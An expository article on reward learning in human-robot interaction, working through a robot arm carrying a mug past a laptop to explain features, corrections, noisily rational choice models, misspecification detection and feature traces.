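# Feature-expansive and similarity-based reward learning in human-robot interaction

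## Reward functions, features and the input people give robots

In reward learning, a robot uses a person's behavior to estimate what they want. The robot stores its estimate as a reward function, which scores states of the world, or whole motions, by how well they match the person's wishes. It then plans the motion with the highest score. Most methods build the score from features, each of which measures one aspect of the task, and the robot learns how much each feature counts. Feature-expansive and similarity-based reward learning, which Andreea Bobu, Anca Dragan and colleagues developed, deal with cases where the robot starts without the right features.

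### A mug, a table and a laptop

Suppose a robot arm carries a mug of coffee across a table with a laptop on it. The person who owns the mug and laptop wants the mug to stay upright, away from the laptop, and low enough that a slip does little harm. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) starts from nearly the same scene, in which the arm takes a cup over the laptop and the person steps in to stop a spill.

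A state is a list of numbers that describes the scene at one moment, such as the positions of the arm's joints and of the objects around it. A trajectory is a sequence of states from the start of the task to the end (some definitions add the actions taken along the way). A feature maps a state to a single number. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, give exact formulas for the three features here:

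- Height is the vertical distance from the robot's hand to the table.
- The laptop feature is 0.3 metres minus the horizontal distance between hand and laptop, or zero if that comes out negative. It peaks at 0.3 directly above the laptop and vanishes 30 centimetres away.
- Tilt is one minus the cosine of the angle between the mug and the vertical, so an upright mug scores zero.

All three numbers rise as things get worse for this person, so all three need negative weights. The laptop feature is the easiest to get backwards because it measures closeness to the laptop.

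The standard reward is linear. Multiply each feature by its weight, add the results, and sum over every state in the trajectory. Writing Φ for the total of a feature along the trajectory τ and θ for its weight:

R(τ) = θ₁Φ₁(τ) + θ₂Φ₂(τ) + θ₃Φ₃(τ)

This example shows how much the weights matter. Path A runs low and straight over the laptop. Path B goes around the laptop, but the arm has to rise over a stack of books. Each path has three recorded states, and the mug stays upright throughout. Ana gives height a weight of −10 and the laptop a weight of −20. Ben has the same features with those two weights swapped.

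| | Height total | Laptop total | Tilt total | Ana's reward | Ben's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A (over the laptop) | 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4 | 0 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.3 | 0 | −4 − 6 = −10 | −8 − 3 = −11 |
| Path B (round it, over the books) | 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.6 | 0 | 0 | −6 | −12 |

Ana prefers B and Ben prefers A. A robot with these features can serve either of them if it can learn that person's weights.

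### Demonstrations, corrections and preference queries

Asking people to state their weights rarely works. Abbeel and Ng (2004) remark in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that they can drive competently but could not confidently write down a reward function for driving well. People also cannot reliably give a robot's trajectory a numerical score, as *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) points out. Researchers therefore rely on input that people can give more easily.

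The oldest kind of input is the demonstration, a full trajectory in which the person shows the robot how to do the task. With a robot arm, the person usually guides it by hand while the motors cancel only gravity, or steers it remotely. Abbeel and Ng explain that simply copying a demonstration fails on a highway because the traffic differs every time, but a reward function still applies when the situation changes.

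A correction is smaller. The person pushes the arm while it is moving, or intervenes in some other way, to change what it is doing. Conventional controllers treat a push as a disturbance, so the arm yields and then goes back to its planned path, and the person has to push again. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, treat the push as evidence about the reward. Their robot first spreads the force of the push along its planned trajectory, which gives a smoothly deformed trajectory that stands for what the person intended. It then compares feature totals on the two trajectories, shifts each weight in proportion to the difference, and replans:

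new weight = old weight + step size × (total on the intended trajectory − total on the planned one)

(Bobu and colleagues print this rule with a minus sign in both papers. The plus sign is what follows from maximising a reward.)

Suppose a robot has Ana's height weight of −10 but gives the laptop no weight. It plans path A, and Ana pushes it onto path B. The laptop total falls by 0.3 and the height total rises by 0.2. With a step size of 30, the laptop weight drops from 0 to −9, as she intended. The height weight also changes, from −10 to −4, although she didn't mean to correct the height. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning, and they reduce it by assuming that each push concerns one feature and updating only the feature that the push most likely targeted. In this example, the height weight stays at −10 and the robot still takes path B. In user studies with a seven-jointed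 arm, participants were able to teach the robot in this way and preferred a robot that learned from their pushes.

With the third kind of input, the preference query, the person chooses which of two trajectories they prefer. Answering takes little effort, but each answer carries one bit of information at most, according to *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020). If Ana picks B over A, the robot can infer only that her laptop weight is more than two thirds the size of her height weight. There are many possible questions, since 20 trajectories make 190 pairs, so much of the research is about which pair to ask about next. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) combines all three kinds of input in a single learner.

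### A model of imperfect choices

The inference about Ana's weights assumed that she never makes a mistake. People do, and a robot that took every choice at face value would soon meet choices that no weights could reconcile. Most of the work here relies on the noisily rational model, or Boltzmann model, which makes better options exponentially more likely:

P(τ) = exp(βR(τ)) / (sum of exp(βR) over all possible trajectories)

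The number β sets how closely choices follow the reward. At zero the person picks at random; as β grows, the best trajectory takes nearly all the probability. With only two options the formula reduces to a much older one, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 and which *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) adapts to pairs of trajectories:

P(B over A) = exp(βR(B)) / (exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B)))

For Ana the rewards are −6 and −10. With β at 1, she picks path B with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−4)), or about 0.98. Ben's two paths differ by one point, and he picks his favourite with probability 0.73. So the model predicts more mistakes when the choice matters less, which seems right. If β falls to 0.1, Ana's probability drops to 0.60 and Ben's to 0.52, close to chance.

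Doubling every weight has the same effect on these probabilities as doubling β, so it is impossible to distinguish the scale of the weights from β using choices alone. Researchers usually fix β at 1. Bobu and colleagues instead let it vary and read a low value as a sign that the robot's features cannot explain what the person did.

The formula describes random slips. It fits less well when people unintentionally change some features because a many-jointed arm is hard to move. Losey and colleagues worry about these errors, which may not average out.

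### Recovering the weights from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and learns behaviour that scores well on it.

Abbeel and Ng's version assumes that the reward is linear in known features. The reward for a way of behaving then depends only on the weights and the average feature totals it produces, so a robot whose totals match the expert's earns the same reward as the expert, whatever the weights are. Their algorithm works towards a match in rounds. In each round, it looks for weights under which the expert beats every behaviour found so far by the widest margin, plans the best behaviour for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It stops when the margin is small. The robot may never find the expert's true weights, but it does not need them to do the same task.

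The number of demonstrations sufficient for Abbeel and Ng's guarantee grows only slightly faster than the number of features, so a robot with three features needs few. If the features cannot express part of the true reward, the robot's shortfall stays within a constant multiple of the largest value that part can take. This bound is small when the missing part is a minor nuisance, but it permits a large loss when the missing part is the laptop.

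Matching totals does not identify a single reward function, because many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. One with every weight at zero, for example, makes all behaviour equally good. Many mixtures of behaviour also produce the same totals. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) choose the probability distribution over trajectories that matches the demonstrated totals and is otherwise as spread out as possible. That distribution has the noisily rational form with β at 1. To learn, the robot adjusts each weight by the difference between the demonstrated total and the total its current weights predict, repeating until the differences vanish.

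"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" models taxi drivers' choice of route, using more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 drivers around Pittsburgh and 22 hand-made features such as road type and number of lanes. On trips held back from training, the predicted route overlapped with the real one for 78.8 per cent of the distance, against 75.3 per cent for an earlier maximum-margin method and 72.4 per cent for predicting the fastest route. The improvement is modest but statistically significant. The domain had fairly obvious useful features and plentiful records.

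The principle determines the distribution over trajectories but not always the weights. Suppose paths A and B are the only ones possible and Ana demonstrates B nine times out of ten. Any weights that put B ahead by about 2.2 points reproduce her behaviour exactly. Weights of −10 for height and −14 for the laptop do this, but so does a laptop weight of −7.3 with height ignored, or a height weight of +11 with the laptop ignored, which would mean that Ana prefers her coffee held high. Only demonstrations in other settings, where height and closeness to the laptop trade off differently, can distinguish between these sets of weights.

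### Learning from the raw state

Unlike the methods above, deep IRL does not take the features as given. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) replaces the weighted sum with a neural network that maps a description of the state to a reward. The training signal hardly changes. For each state, the algorithm compares how often the demonstrator visited it with how often the current reward would lead the robot there. It then uses backpropagation, the standard procedure, to work out from this difference how each network parameter should change. With one linear output and no hidden layers, the method reduces to the 2008 one.

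A deeper network can represent rewards that no weighted sum of the inputs can. If its input is the raw state, its inner layers have to construct the features the task requires. Wulfmeier and colleagues showed this on small grid worlds with computer-generated demonstrations, and later papers apply the approach to practical navigation problems. *Watch This* (2016) feeds sensor measurements to such a network to plan paths through urban environments. *Learning Autonomous Docking Operation of Fully Actuated Autonomous Surface Vessel* (2024) uses one for docking a boat, with one block extracting features and another turning them into a map of rewards.

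### Incomplete features or ambiguous data

Hand-designed features are efficient, but someone has to think of them all beforehand. Bobu and colleagues consider this impossible for most real tasks, even for expert designers. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) similarly argue that in driving, a poor feature set produces a model that fails to capture the user's preferences.

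Suppose the robot in the mug example has no laptop feature, and Ana again pushes the arm from path A to path B. Only the total for height changes, and it goes up, so the robot infers that she minds height less than it had estimated. This inference is false even though her correction was sensible, and more corrections of the same kind would make the error worse. This condition, in which no reward the robot can express matches what the person wants, is called misspecification.

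Learning from the raw state avoids that problem, but the data are ambiguous. In the arm experiments of Bobu and colleagues, the raw state includes 27 position coordinates, and a flexible network can find many functions of them that fit a handful of demonstrations. Someone who steers the mug around the laptop may also have kept it upright and followed a curved line. Any of these patterns that the person doesn't care about is a spurious correlation, and the network can't determine from the demonstrations which explanation is right. More varied demonstrations would rule out the wrong explanations, but people would have to do more work to provide them.

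Bobu and colleagues tested how well deep IRL learns rewards from a limited number of demonstrations. When the true reward depended only on height, ten demonstrations were enough for it to learn a good reward. It had 20 demonstrations when the reward combined height with the laptop, and 30 when the reward also included distance from a person. It learned roughly where the laptop and the person were but got the trade-off between the features wrong. The researchers were proposing a rival method, though they took care to collect varied demonstrations for deep IRL. They also acknowledge that more data might remove the weakness in related tests, which stopped at ten demonstrations. However, 30 careful demonstrations are already a lot for a person at home with a new robot.

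One compromise, from Katz and colleagues, is to keep the hand-made features and have a neural network learn additional ones from preference queries. But each answer provides only one bit of information, so a flexible model can need a great many answers.

The input people give can also be a source of trouble. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, observe that a person who drags an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. When they placed a cup beside the laptop and taught only by moving the arm, none of the four models they tested learned that the laptop was the object to avoid. The tests were small, and the researchers generated the movements themselves. Still, the movements fitted either object equally well, so no choice of network could have recovered the distinction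 from them. Bobu and colleagues likewise proposed changing what the robot asks for. They first proposed feature traces, which are movements that teach one missing feature at a time, and later similarity queries, which ask the person which motions are alike.

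## Missing features and how a robot can notice them

A robot can ask a person to teach it a missing feature only if it notices that one is missing. The learning rules described so far don't detect missing features. These rules return some set of weights whatever the person does, and the robot plans with those weights.

### What misspecification means

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) assumes that a person ranks trajectories consistently, so that some reward function R* would reproduce the ranking. The robot searches a family of reward functions R_θ, one for each setting θ of the weights. The family is misspecified when R* is far from every member. Misspecification is a matter of degree, since a family that omits only a minor feature is still nearly right. It also depends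 on the person. Height, tilt and closeness to the laptop are enough for Ana, but not for a neighbour who also wants the arm to stay away from his face.

Misspecification is different from uncertainty. Many methods hold a probability for every θ instead of a single best guess, which makes the robot more careful when several settings fit the data. But those probabilities have to sum to one over the family, so if the true reward lies outside it, the robot can still become very sure of a wrong member. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) explain that the error arises because people choose their input according to their own representation of the task, while the robot interprets it as if they had used the robot's.

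Bobu and colleagues note that the choice of features limits which rewards a robot can learn, however flexible the function that combines them. For example, a robot whose only features are height and tilt can't distinguish an upright mug 20 centimetres above the table, directly over the laptop, from one at the same height over bare wood. Both states have height 0.2 and tilt 0, so any function of those two numbers gives them the same score. Unlike a weighted sum, a neural network could learn that height matters only above 30 centimetres, but it has no input from which to learn about the laptop.

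There is a partial exception when a known feature happens to vary with the missing one. If the arm always passes low over the laptop and high over everything else, height carries some information about the laptop, and a flexible network will use it as a substitute. This stops working when the arm's routes change.

### A push that the robot misreads

When Ana pushed the arm from path A to path B, the robot without a laptop feature lowered its estimate of how much she minded height. With the earlier step size of 30, that one push moved its height weight from −10 to −4.

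When the robot replans, path A scores −1.6 and path B −2.4, so it goes over the laptop again and Ana has to push again. This time the weight on height rises from −4 to +2, and path B scores higher, 1.2 to 0.8. To Ana, the lesson seems to have worked. But the robot now treats height as good, and on an empty table it would lift her coffee as high as it can reach. The safeguard of Losey and colleagues, which updates only one feature per push, makes no difference here because height is the only feature that changed.

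*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the same error in the other direction. A person pushes a robot's arm away from her body, which also moves it nearer the table. The robot has no feature for distance to people, so it learns to keep close to the table.

### How much an omitted feature can cost

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, quantify the danger of missing features. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of features and that the learner sees only a linear transformation of those features, in the simplest case a subset. The learner can match the teacher's average totals for the transformed features. They scale the true weights to length one and define the teaching risk as the largest change in true reward that a length-one change in the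 features can cause without the learner seeing any difference. If the learner just lacks some features, the risk is the length of the part of the weight vector for those features.

Leaving tilt aside, Ana's weights of −10 and −20 form a vector of length 22.4. A robot without the laptop feature has a teaching risk of 20/22.4, or 0.89. For Ben, whose two weights are swapped, the risk is 0.45. When the learner matches the teacher exactly on the features it can observe, its loss in true reward is at most the risk times the distance between the two behaviours' true feature totals times the length of the weight vector. Suppose a path C has the same height total as B, 0.6, but passes over the laptop and has a laptop total of 0.3. The robot can't distinguish C from B, though Ana scores C at −12 and B at −6. The loss of 6 equals the bound (0.89 × 0.3 × 22.4).

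When a learner cannot perceive all the features that determine reward, even an optimal demonstration can teach it poorly. Haug and colleagues describe five cells in a row, with rewards that rise from −1 on the left to 1 on the right, and a learner that can only perceive whether it is in the middle cell. The best behaviour is to go right and move back and forth between the two rightmost cells. To the learner, this looks identical to going left and moving between the two leftmost cells, which have the lowest rewards. A teacher who instead alternates between the middle cell and the cell to its right earns less reward, but the learner's worst possible mistake is then much less severe.

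Haug and colleagues also prove that if the teaching risk is above zero, the teacher's best behaviour looks imperfect under every reward the learner can express, except the one that scores everything zero. A learner could take these apparent mistakes as a clue that it is missing a feature. The clue weakens as the risk shrinks, so a slight omission is hard to notice. The proof also assumes that the attainable feature totals form a region with a smooth boundary. That assumption fails when A and B are the only paths, and a liking for height then explains Ana's choice of B perfectly.

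In simulated grid worlds with 100 features, learners with a lower teaching risk performed more consistently. Many learners with a high risk also did well, so the bound is pessimistic. When the teacher could add features one at a time, choosing the feature that most reduced the risk worked clearly better than choosing at random. However, the teacher needs to know the true weights and exactly what the learner perceives, and a person at home with a robot doesn't know either in that form.

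The bound implies that the harm is small when the omission is small and the possible behaviours do not differ too widely. Small errors of another kind can do more harm. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the learned reward is correct everywhere except at one stepping stone on the way to the goal, where it is a twentieth of the reward at the goal. An agent that maximises this learned reward on average stays there and never reaches the goal.

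*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a machine that keeps optimising an incomplete objective. A person values several attributes and always prefers more of each, but the objective includes only some of them. The attributes compete because resources are limited. The machine improves its objective step by step for as long as it can. If it settles at a final state, every omitted attribute has fallen to its lowest possible value, because otherwise the machine could have given up a little more of it to increase an attribute the objective includes.

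Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers put only the first two in the objective. Suppose these start at 1 each and the other two at 7, and that none can fall below zero. As the system raises the first two together, the true value climbs from 16 to 20, when all four equal 5. It then falls to 14.1, when the first two reach 7.07 and the others reach zero. The objective rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1, so anyone who watched only the objective would see steady progress.

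Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also identify when the person's loss can grow without limit. Any large enough change to the world has to be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one unmentioned attribute has to be able to fall far enough. A robot arm on a single trip across a table does not fit these conditions well, because the damage can't exceed the cost of replacing a laptop and cleaning a carpet. The trade-off behind the first result still applies. The robot's objective doesn't include clearance from the laptop, so the robot gives up clearance for any reduction in height.

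One remedy for an incomplete objective is for the machine to leave every unmentioned attribute as it found it. Gains in a suitably chosen objective are then real gains, but it is hard to protect attributes that nobody has listed. The other is for the person to revise the objective regularly so that it contains whatever matters most at that moment. This guarantees improvement if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. Physical corrections give the person regular chances to revise the objective, but a robot with a fixed list of features cannot add to it.

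### Estimating confidence from demonstrations

Bobu and colleagues look for missing features by estimating β, the noisily rational model's measure of how closely choices follow the reward, along with the weights. They call the estimate situational confidence, and a low value is the warning sign. For demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. List the candidates. Every weight vector has length one, so that the robot can compare β across them. With three features, their grid contains 19 weight vectors and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100.
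2. Give all 171 pairs of weights and β the same probability.
3. For each pair, calculate how probable the demonstration is under the noisily rational model. This requires a sum over all possible trajectories, which is out of reach, so they use a sample of 1,500 that they obtained by planning with random weights.
4. Multiply each pair's probability by the result and rescale so that the total is one. Repeat for every further demonstration.
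5. For each weight vector, find the most probable β. If all of these are below a threshold, raise a flag.

An example with two paths shows why β falls. Suppose that under some weights the demonstrated path scores four points worse than the alternative. The model then gives the demonstration a probability of 0.018 if β is 1, and 0.49 if β is 0.01. The demonstration therefore shifts the robot's belief towards low β for those weights. If this happens for all 19 weight vectors, none of them explains the demonstration. And since all weights lead to nearly the same predictions when β is close to zero, the robot's belief about the weights barely changes.

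Twelve people tested this by guiding a seven-jointed robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf, past a laptop, and down to a table. The robot's features were efficiency of movement, distance from the table and closeness to the laptop. The researchers compared the robot's belief after one demonstration with its belief after all 12.

| What participants tried to do | Feature available to the robot? | After one demonstration | After all 12 |
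|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Yes | High confidence in the right weights for 10 of the 12 | Right weights, fairly high confidence |
| Avoid their own body | No | Low confidence in all weights | Confidence lower still |
| Avoid their own body, from another starting position | No | High confidence in the laptop feature for some, low confidence for others | Some lean towards the laptop, with reduced confidence |
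| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer | Right weights, reasonably high confidence |

The first two cases went as the researchers had hoped. In the third, some routes that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently drew the wrong conclusion from them. In the fourth, the feature added up the distance to the table over the whole trajectory, so the ideal demonstration would lower the cup to the table immediately and then slide it along. Most people lowered it gradually, which is a sensible way to move a cup of coffee, but under that formula their demonstrations looked like mistakes.

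### Estimating confidence from a single push

A correction demands a faster answer, because the arm is moving while the person pushes. Updating a full grid of weights and β would take too long. Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate β first, from the effort of the push. The robot works out the trajectory that the push implies and how far each feature total changes. It then searches for the gentlest push that would have produced the same changes. If the person worked much harder than necessary, they were probably trying to achieve something else:

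β = k / (2 × (effort of the actual push² − effort of the gentlest push²))

Here effort is the overall size of the torques on the joints, and k is the number of joints, seven for this arm. (The 2020 version also multiplies the difference by a constant for how much people mind effort.)

Suppose Ana pushes mostly sideways, away from the laptop, with an effort of 4, and an upward push of 1 would have raised the arm just as much. The squared efforts are 16 and 1, so β is 7 / (2 × 15), or 0.23. Now suppose she wants the arm higher and pushes almost straight up, again with an effort of 4, when a perfectly aimed push would have taken 3.8. The squared efforts are 16 and 14.44, so β is 7 / (2 × 1.56), or 2.24. The second estimate is nearly ten times higher, although she pushed equally hard.

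The robot needs something to compare these values with before it can interpret them. Bobu and colleagues collected pushes from 12 people who were asked to correct either the arm's distance from the table, its distance from the person, or the angle of the cup. The robot did not learn during this stage. Afterwards, they estimated β with different features removed from the robot's list, so that the same push could count as explained or unexplained. The estimates were significantly higher for explained pushes (p = 0.0017), while those for unexplained pushes clustered near zero. Unexplained pushes still noticeably changed the features on the list, which can lead the robot to learn false lessons like the one about height.

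From these labelled pushes the robot can turn a new β into a probability p that its features explain the push. Written for rewards, the update becomes, in outline:

new weight = old weight + step size × p × (total on the intended trajectory − total on the planned one)

The full rule also adjusts p for the size of the feature change. If p is 1, the rule is the ordinary update. If p is 0.1, Ana's first push moves the height weight from −10 to −9.4 instead of −4. The robot still goes over the laptop, but its height weight, which was already right, barely changes.

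### The user study

Bobu and colleagues then let the robot learn while people corrected it. Another 12 participants, 10 of them with a technical background, used both the ordinary rule and the new one without being told how either worked. The arm carried a cup either too high or at the wrong angle. Each fault appeared in two tasks, one in which the robot had the relevant feature and one in which it did not. The researchers showed participants the faulty motion and the motion they should teach, so everyone had the same goal.

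When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the desired feature values (p = 0.001), and its weights wandered less along the way. When the robot had the feature, the two rules did not differ significantly. That is encouraging, but a study of 12 people could easily miss a modest loss from estimating β. The 2020 paper adds demonstrations but reports the same study of corrections, so the two papers provide a single test of learning from corrections.

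In the questionnaire, participants reported less unintended learning with the new rule (p = 0.0046). They did not report a significant difference in whether the robot did the task as they wanted or understood what they wanted. This fits the method, which keeps the robot from learning the wrong preference but doesn't enable it to learn the right one, so the robot still leaves the cup tilted when someone wants it upright.

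### Other causes of low confidence

A low β is weaker evidence of a missing feature than the user study might suggest, because the participants had clear instructions and the researchers knew which features they had removed. At home, a clumsy push can also produce a low β. If Ana wants the arm higher but pushes at a bad angle, with an effort of 4 where 1 would have been enough, β is 0.23, the same as when she was protecting the laptop. β also depends on how hard she pushes. If she pushes twice as hard in the same direction and the features change in proportion, the efforts become 8 and 2, and β falls to 0.06 although her aim is no worse.

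The noisily rational model can also be wrong. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a poor set of features from a poor model of how people choose. For example, when people lowered the cup gradually, their movements looked noisy even though the robot had the right feature. In *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, Bobu and Peng (2022) add the case where the robot has already learned a feature, but badly. The person then needs to give more examples of that feature, and asking them for a new one would waste their time.

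The share of low-confidence readings that are false alarms depends heavily on how often pushes concern a missing feature. Suppose one push in ten does, and that 90 per cent of those pushes produce low confidence, compared with 30 per cent of ordinary ones. Out of 100 pushes, 9 low readings would come from a missing feature and 27 from ordinary pushes, so three quarters of the low readings would be false alarms. The published method starts by treating explained and unexplained pushes as equally likely, which would make the robot infer a missing feature too often in a home with these rates.

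High confidence can also mislead, as it did when people keeping the robot away from their own bodies also kept it away from the laptop. Bobu and Peng call this feature confusion and consider it more fundamental than the other problems. It gets worse as the robot's reward becomes more flexible, because a flexible reward can explain almost any single input. A deep network that works from the raw state might fit every push Ana makes and never detect a missing feature. All the tests described here used a handful of features and one kind of motion task, conditions under which detection should be easiest.

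### More data, disagreement between networks, and questions

Random mistakes tend to cancel out as the robot receives more input, but a missing feature keeps producing input that no single set of weights can explain. Twelve demonstrations were enough to decide the case of the cup and the table, but Bobu and Peng point out that a robot in the middle of a task has to decide after a few observations. The extra input also has to be varied. If every demonstration that avoids Ana also avoids the laptop, adding more of them doesn't help. Nor does more input cancel errors that always go the same way, such as those caused by an arm that is awkward to lift.

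For learned features and rewards, researchers often train several networks in the same way and compare their predictions. Strong disagreement suggests that the robot has met something its training did not cover. The method needs no formula for human effort, but it multiplies the computation needed for training. Disagreement also doesn't show whether a feature is missing or has too few training examples. Agreement is only weak evidence that the predictions are correct, because networks that learned from the same ambiguous data can all make the same mistake.

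The robot can also stop and ask. Ana could say in one sentence whether she meant the height or the laptop, and the robot would learn more from her answer than from many more pushes. But asking interrupts the task, and if three out of four alarms were false, she would soon stop answering. She would also need to know what the robot already measures before she could tell it what is missing. A list on a screen would be enough for three named features. For features that a network has learned, Bobu and Peng find that researchers have done much less work on ways for a robot to show people what it has learned.

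## Feature traces: teaching a robot one feature at a time

Once a robot suspects that a feature is missing, it can stop and ask the person about that feature alone. Bobu and colleagues introduced the feature trace for this purpose, a movement that starts where the feature is strongly expressed and ends where it is not, with the value falling along the way. Ana can teach the robot about her laptop without carrying a mug across the table or deciding yet how much the laptop matters compared with height.

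### Ordered states instead of scores

In symbols, a feature trace is a sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ for which φ(sᵢ) ≥ φ(sⱼ) whenever i < j, where φ is the feature the person is teaching. A high value of φ means the feature is strongly present, whether that is good or bad. The laptop feature measures closeness to the laptop, so Ana's traces start in the place she likes least.

The simplest alternative would be to have Ana score individual arm positions out of 10 and train a network to predict her scores. Bobu and colleagues reject this because the network would need a very large number of scores, and people's scores for single states are unreliable, just as their scores for whole trajectories are. If Ana gives the same position a 7 and later a 5, the network has to fit both. She would find it much easier to say that 10 centimetres from the laptop is worse than 20, and a trace requires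 only comparisons like this. One sweep of the arm contains hundreds of them.

Traces also cover states that demonstrations leave out. To teach a robot to keep coffee away from a keyboard, a person starts the trace with the mug over the keyboard. Someone demonstrating how to carry the coffee never holds the mug there, so the robot doesn't learn from the demonstration how that position compares with one near the keyboard's edge.

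### Teaching distance from the laptop

Ana places the robot's hand directly above the middle of the laptop and starts recording. She moves the hand sideways until she is comfortable with the distance, then stops. This recording is one trace, and she makes several more in different directions and at different heights.

The point where a trace stops shows the robot how far the feature reaches, which is 30 centimetres in Bobu and colleagues' formula. Traces in several directions show that the zone surrounds the laptop, and traces at several heights show that height doesn't matter. If every trace went left at the same height, a network could not distinguish "far from the laptop" from "further left". Bobu and colleagues point out that recording the same trace ten times is no better than recording it once.

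The laptop's position raises a similar problem. If it never moves during teaching, the network can fit every trace by learning to avoid one spot on the table. Bobu and colleagues therefore treat a laptop that has moved as a separate, harder feature to teach. Its traces have to include the laptop in various positions, and the researchers collected 40 instead of the usual 20.

A person can guide a small arm by hand, while remote control or a simulator suits larger machines. Ngui, McBeth and colleagues (2024) emphasise in *Extended Reality System for Robotic Learning from Human Demonstration* that guiding a physical arm requires the person to put the robot in exactly the states it is supposed to avoid. Using an empty mug makes this safe for the laptop, but a trace that teaches the robot to keep a knife away from someone's face would still be dangerous. Ngui and colleagues instead let people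 move a virtual arm through a headset.

### From traces to a feature function

A neural network represents the new feature. It takes in the raw state, passes it through two layers of 64 units and puts out a single number. Training proceeds in these steps:

1. **Build the ordered pairs.** Take every pair of states within a trace. The earlier state should have the higher value.
2. **Build the equivalence pairs.** Pair the first state of each trace with the first state of every other trace, and do the same for the last states. The two states in such a pair should have equal values.
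3. **Predict each comparison.** The probability that state s has a higher value than state s′ follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with feature values in place of rewards.
4. **Calculate the two losses**, which measure how badly the predictions fit the pairs.
5. **Adjust the network** by gradient descent to reduce the combined loss, and repeat for 100 passes through the data.
6. **Rescale the output** using the largest and smallest values on the training data, so that the feature's later weight in the reward can be compared with the weights of other features.

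The losses are:

ordered loss = −(sum over ordered pairs of log P(s above s′))

equivalence loss = −(sum over equivalence pairs of log P(s above s′) + log P(s′ above s))

total loss = ordered loss + λ × equivalence loss

Suppose Ana's trace passes over a point above the laptop and then a point 20 centimetres away. If an untrained network gives the first point a value of 1.0 and the second 1.2, the predicted probability of the right order is 0.45 and the pair adds 0.80 to the ordered loss. If training raises the first value to 3 and lowers the second to 1, the probability rises to 0.88 and the pair adds only 0.13. People's hands wander, so a few pairs in any trace will be in the wrong order. Because the model treats each comparison as a probability, these pairs raise the loss slightly and the many right ones outweigh them.

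The ordered loss is not sufficient by itself. Imagine that along one trace, to the left of the laptop, the network's values fall from 5 to 3, and that along another, to the right, they fall from 2 to 0. Both traces are in perfect order. Yet according to this network, a mug 30 centimetres to the left is closer to the laptop than a mug directly above it. The equivalence loss penalises this. The two starting states differ by 3 and contribute 3.10 to the loss, compared with 1.39, the lowest possible contribution, if they had the same value. (Bobu and colleagues also tried penalising the squared difference, which gave worse results.)

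### Counting the pairs

A trace of 39 states contains 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 ordered pairs, so ten traces contain 7,410. Ten traces can be paired in 45 ways, and each pairing gives one pair of starts and one pair of ends, for a total of 90 equivalence pairs. With so few equivalence pairs relative to ordered pairs, the network can learn quite different start values for different traces, and quite different end values. To prevent this, Bobu and colleagues include each equivalence pair five times and set λ to 10, so the 90 pairs count as much as 4,500.

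Bobu and colleagues reported an average trace length of 39 states in 2021 but 31 in the 2022 version, although the statistical results for the same experiments are identical in both. With 31 states, ten traces give 4,650 ordered pairs, and the number of equivalence pairs stays at 90. The difference doesn't affect the argument, but it matters when comparing how much data different methods used.

These totals overstate how much information the data contain. The order of neighbouring states in a trace determines the order of all the other pairs. Ten traces of 39 states therefore contain 380 separate facts about order, and neighbouring facts are nearly the same. Using all the pairs still helps when the movement is shaky, because states from opposite ends of a trace are almost never in the wrong order, even when some neighbouring states are.

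### Starting or stopping partway

By default, every trace runs from the highest value of the feature to the lowest. Sometimes that is awkward. Ana may want to start a trace 15 centimetres from the laptop because a lamp is in the way. She can then give a start value of 50 per cent, or an end value if she stops early. (The 2021 version asks for a rating between 0 and 10.)

Training uses these values to adjust the equivalence pairs. The network's range is the gap between its current highest and lowest outputs. Before comparing two starting states, the algorithm adds (1 − start value) × range to each output. Before comparing two end states, it subtracts end value × range. If the range is 4 and Ana's trace starts at 50 per cent, the algorithm adds 2 to that state's output and trains the sum to match the output of a normal start, which is 4. This moves the state's own output towards 2, halfway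 up the range.

The option brings back some of the numerical judgement that traces were supposed to avoid, but Ana has to supply at most two numbers per trace. Only one of the six features that Bobu and colleagues tested required any.

### Limits of the output and gaps in the order

In 2021, Bobu and colleagues defined a feature as a number between 0 and 1. Two values can differ by at most 1, so the highest probability the Bradley-Terry formula can give to any comparison is e / (e + 1), or about 0.73. Even when one state is directly above the laptop and the other is at the far side of the table, the model gives a 27% chance that a person will order them wrongly. Each ordered pair therefore adds at least 0.31 to the loss, however well the network has learned.

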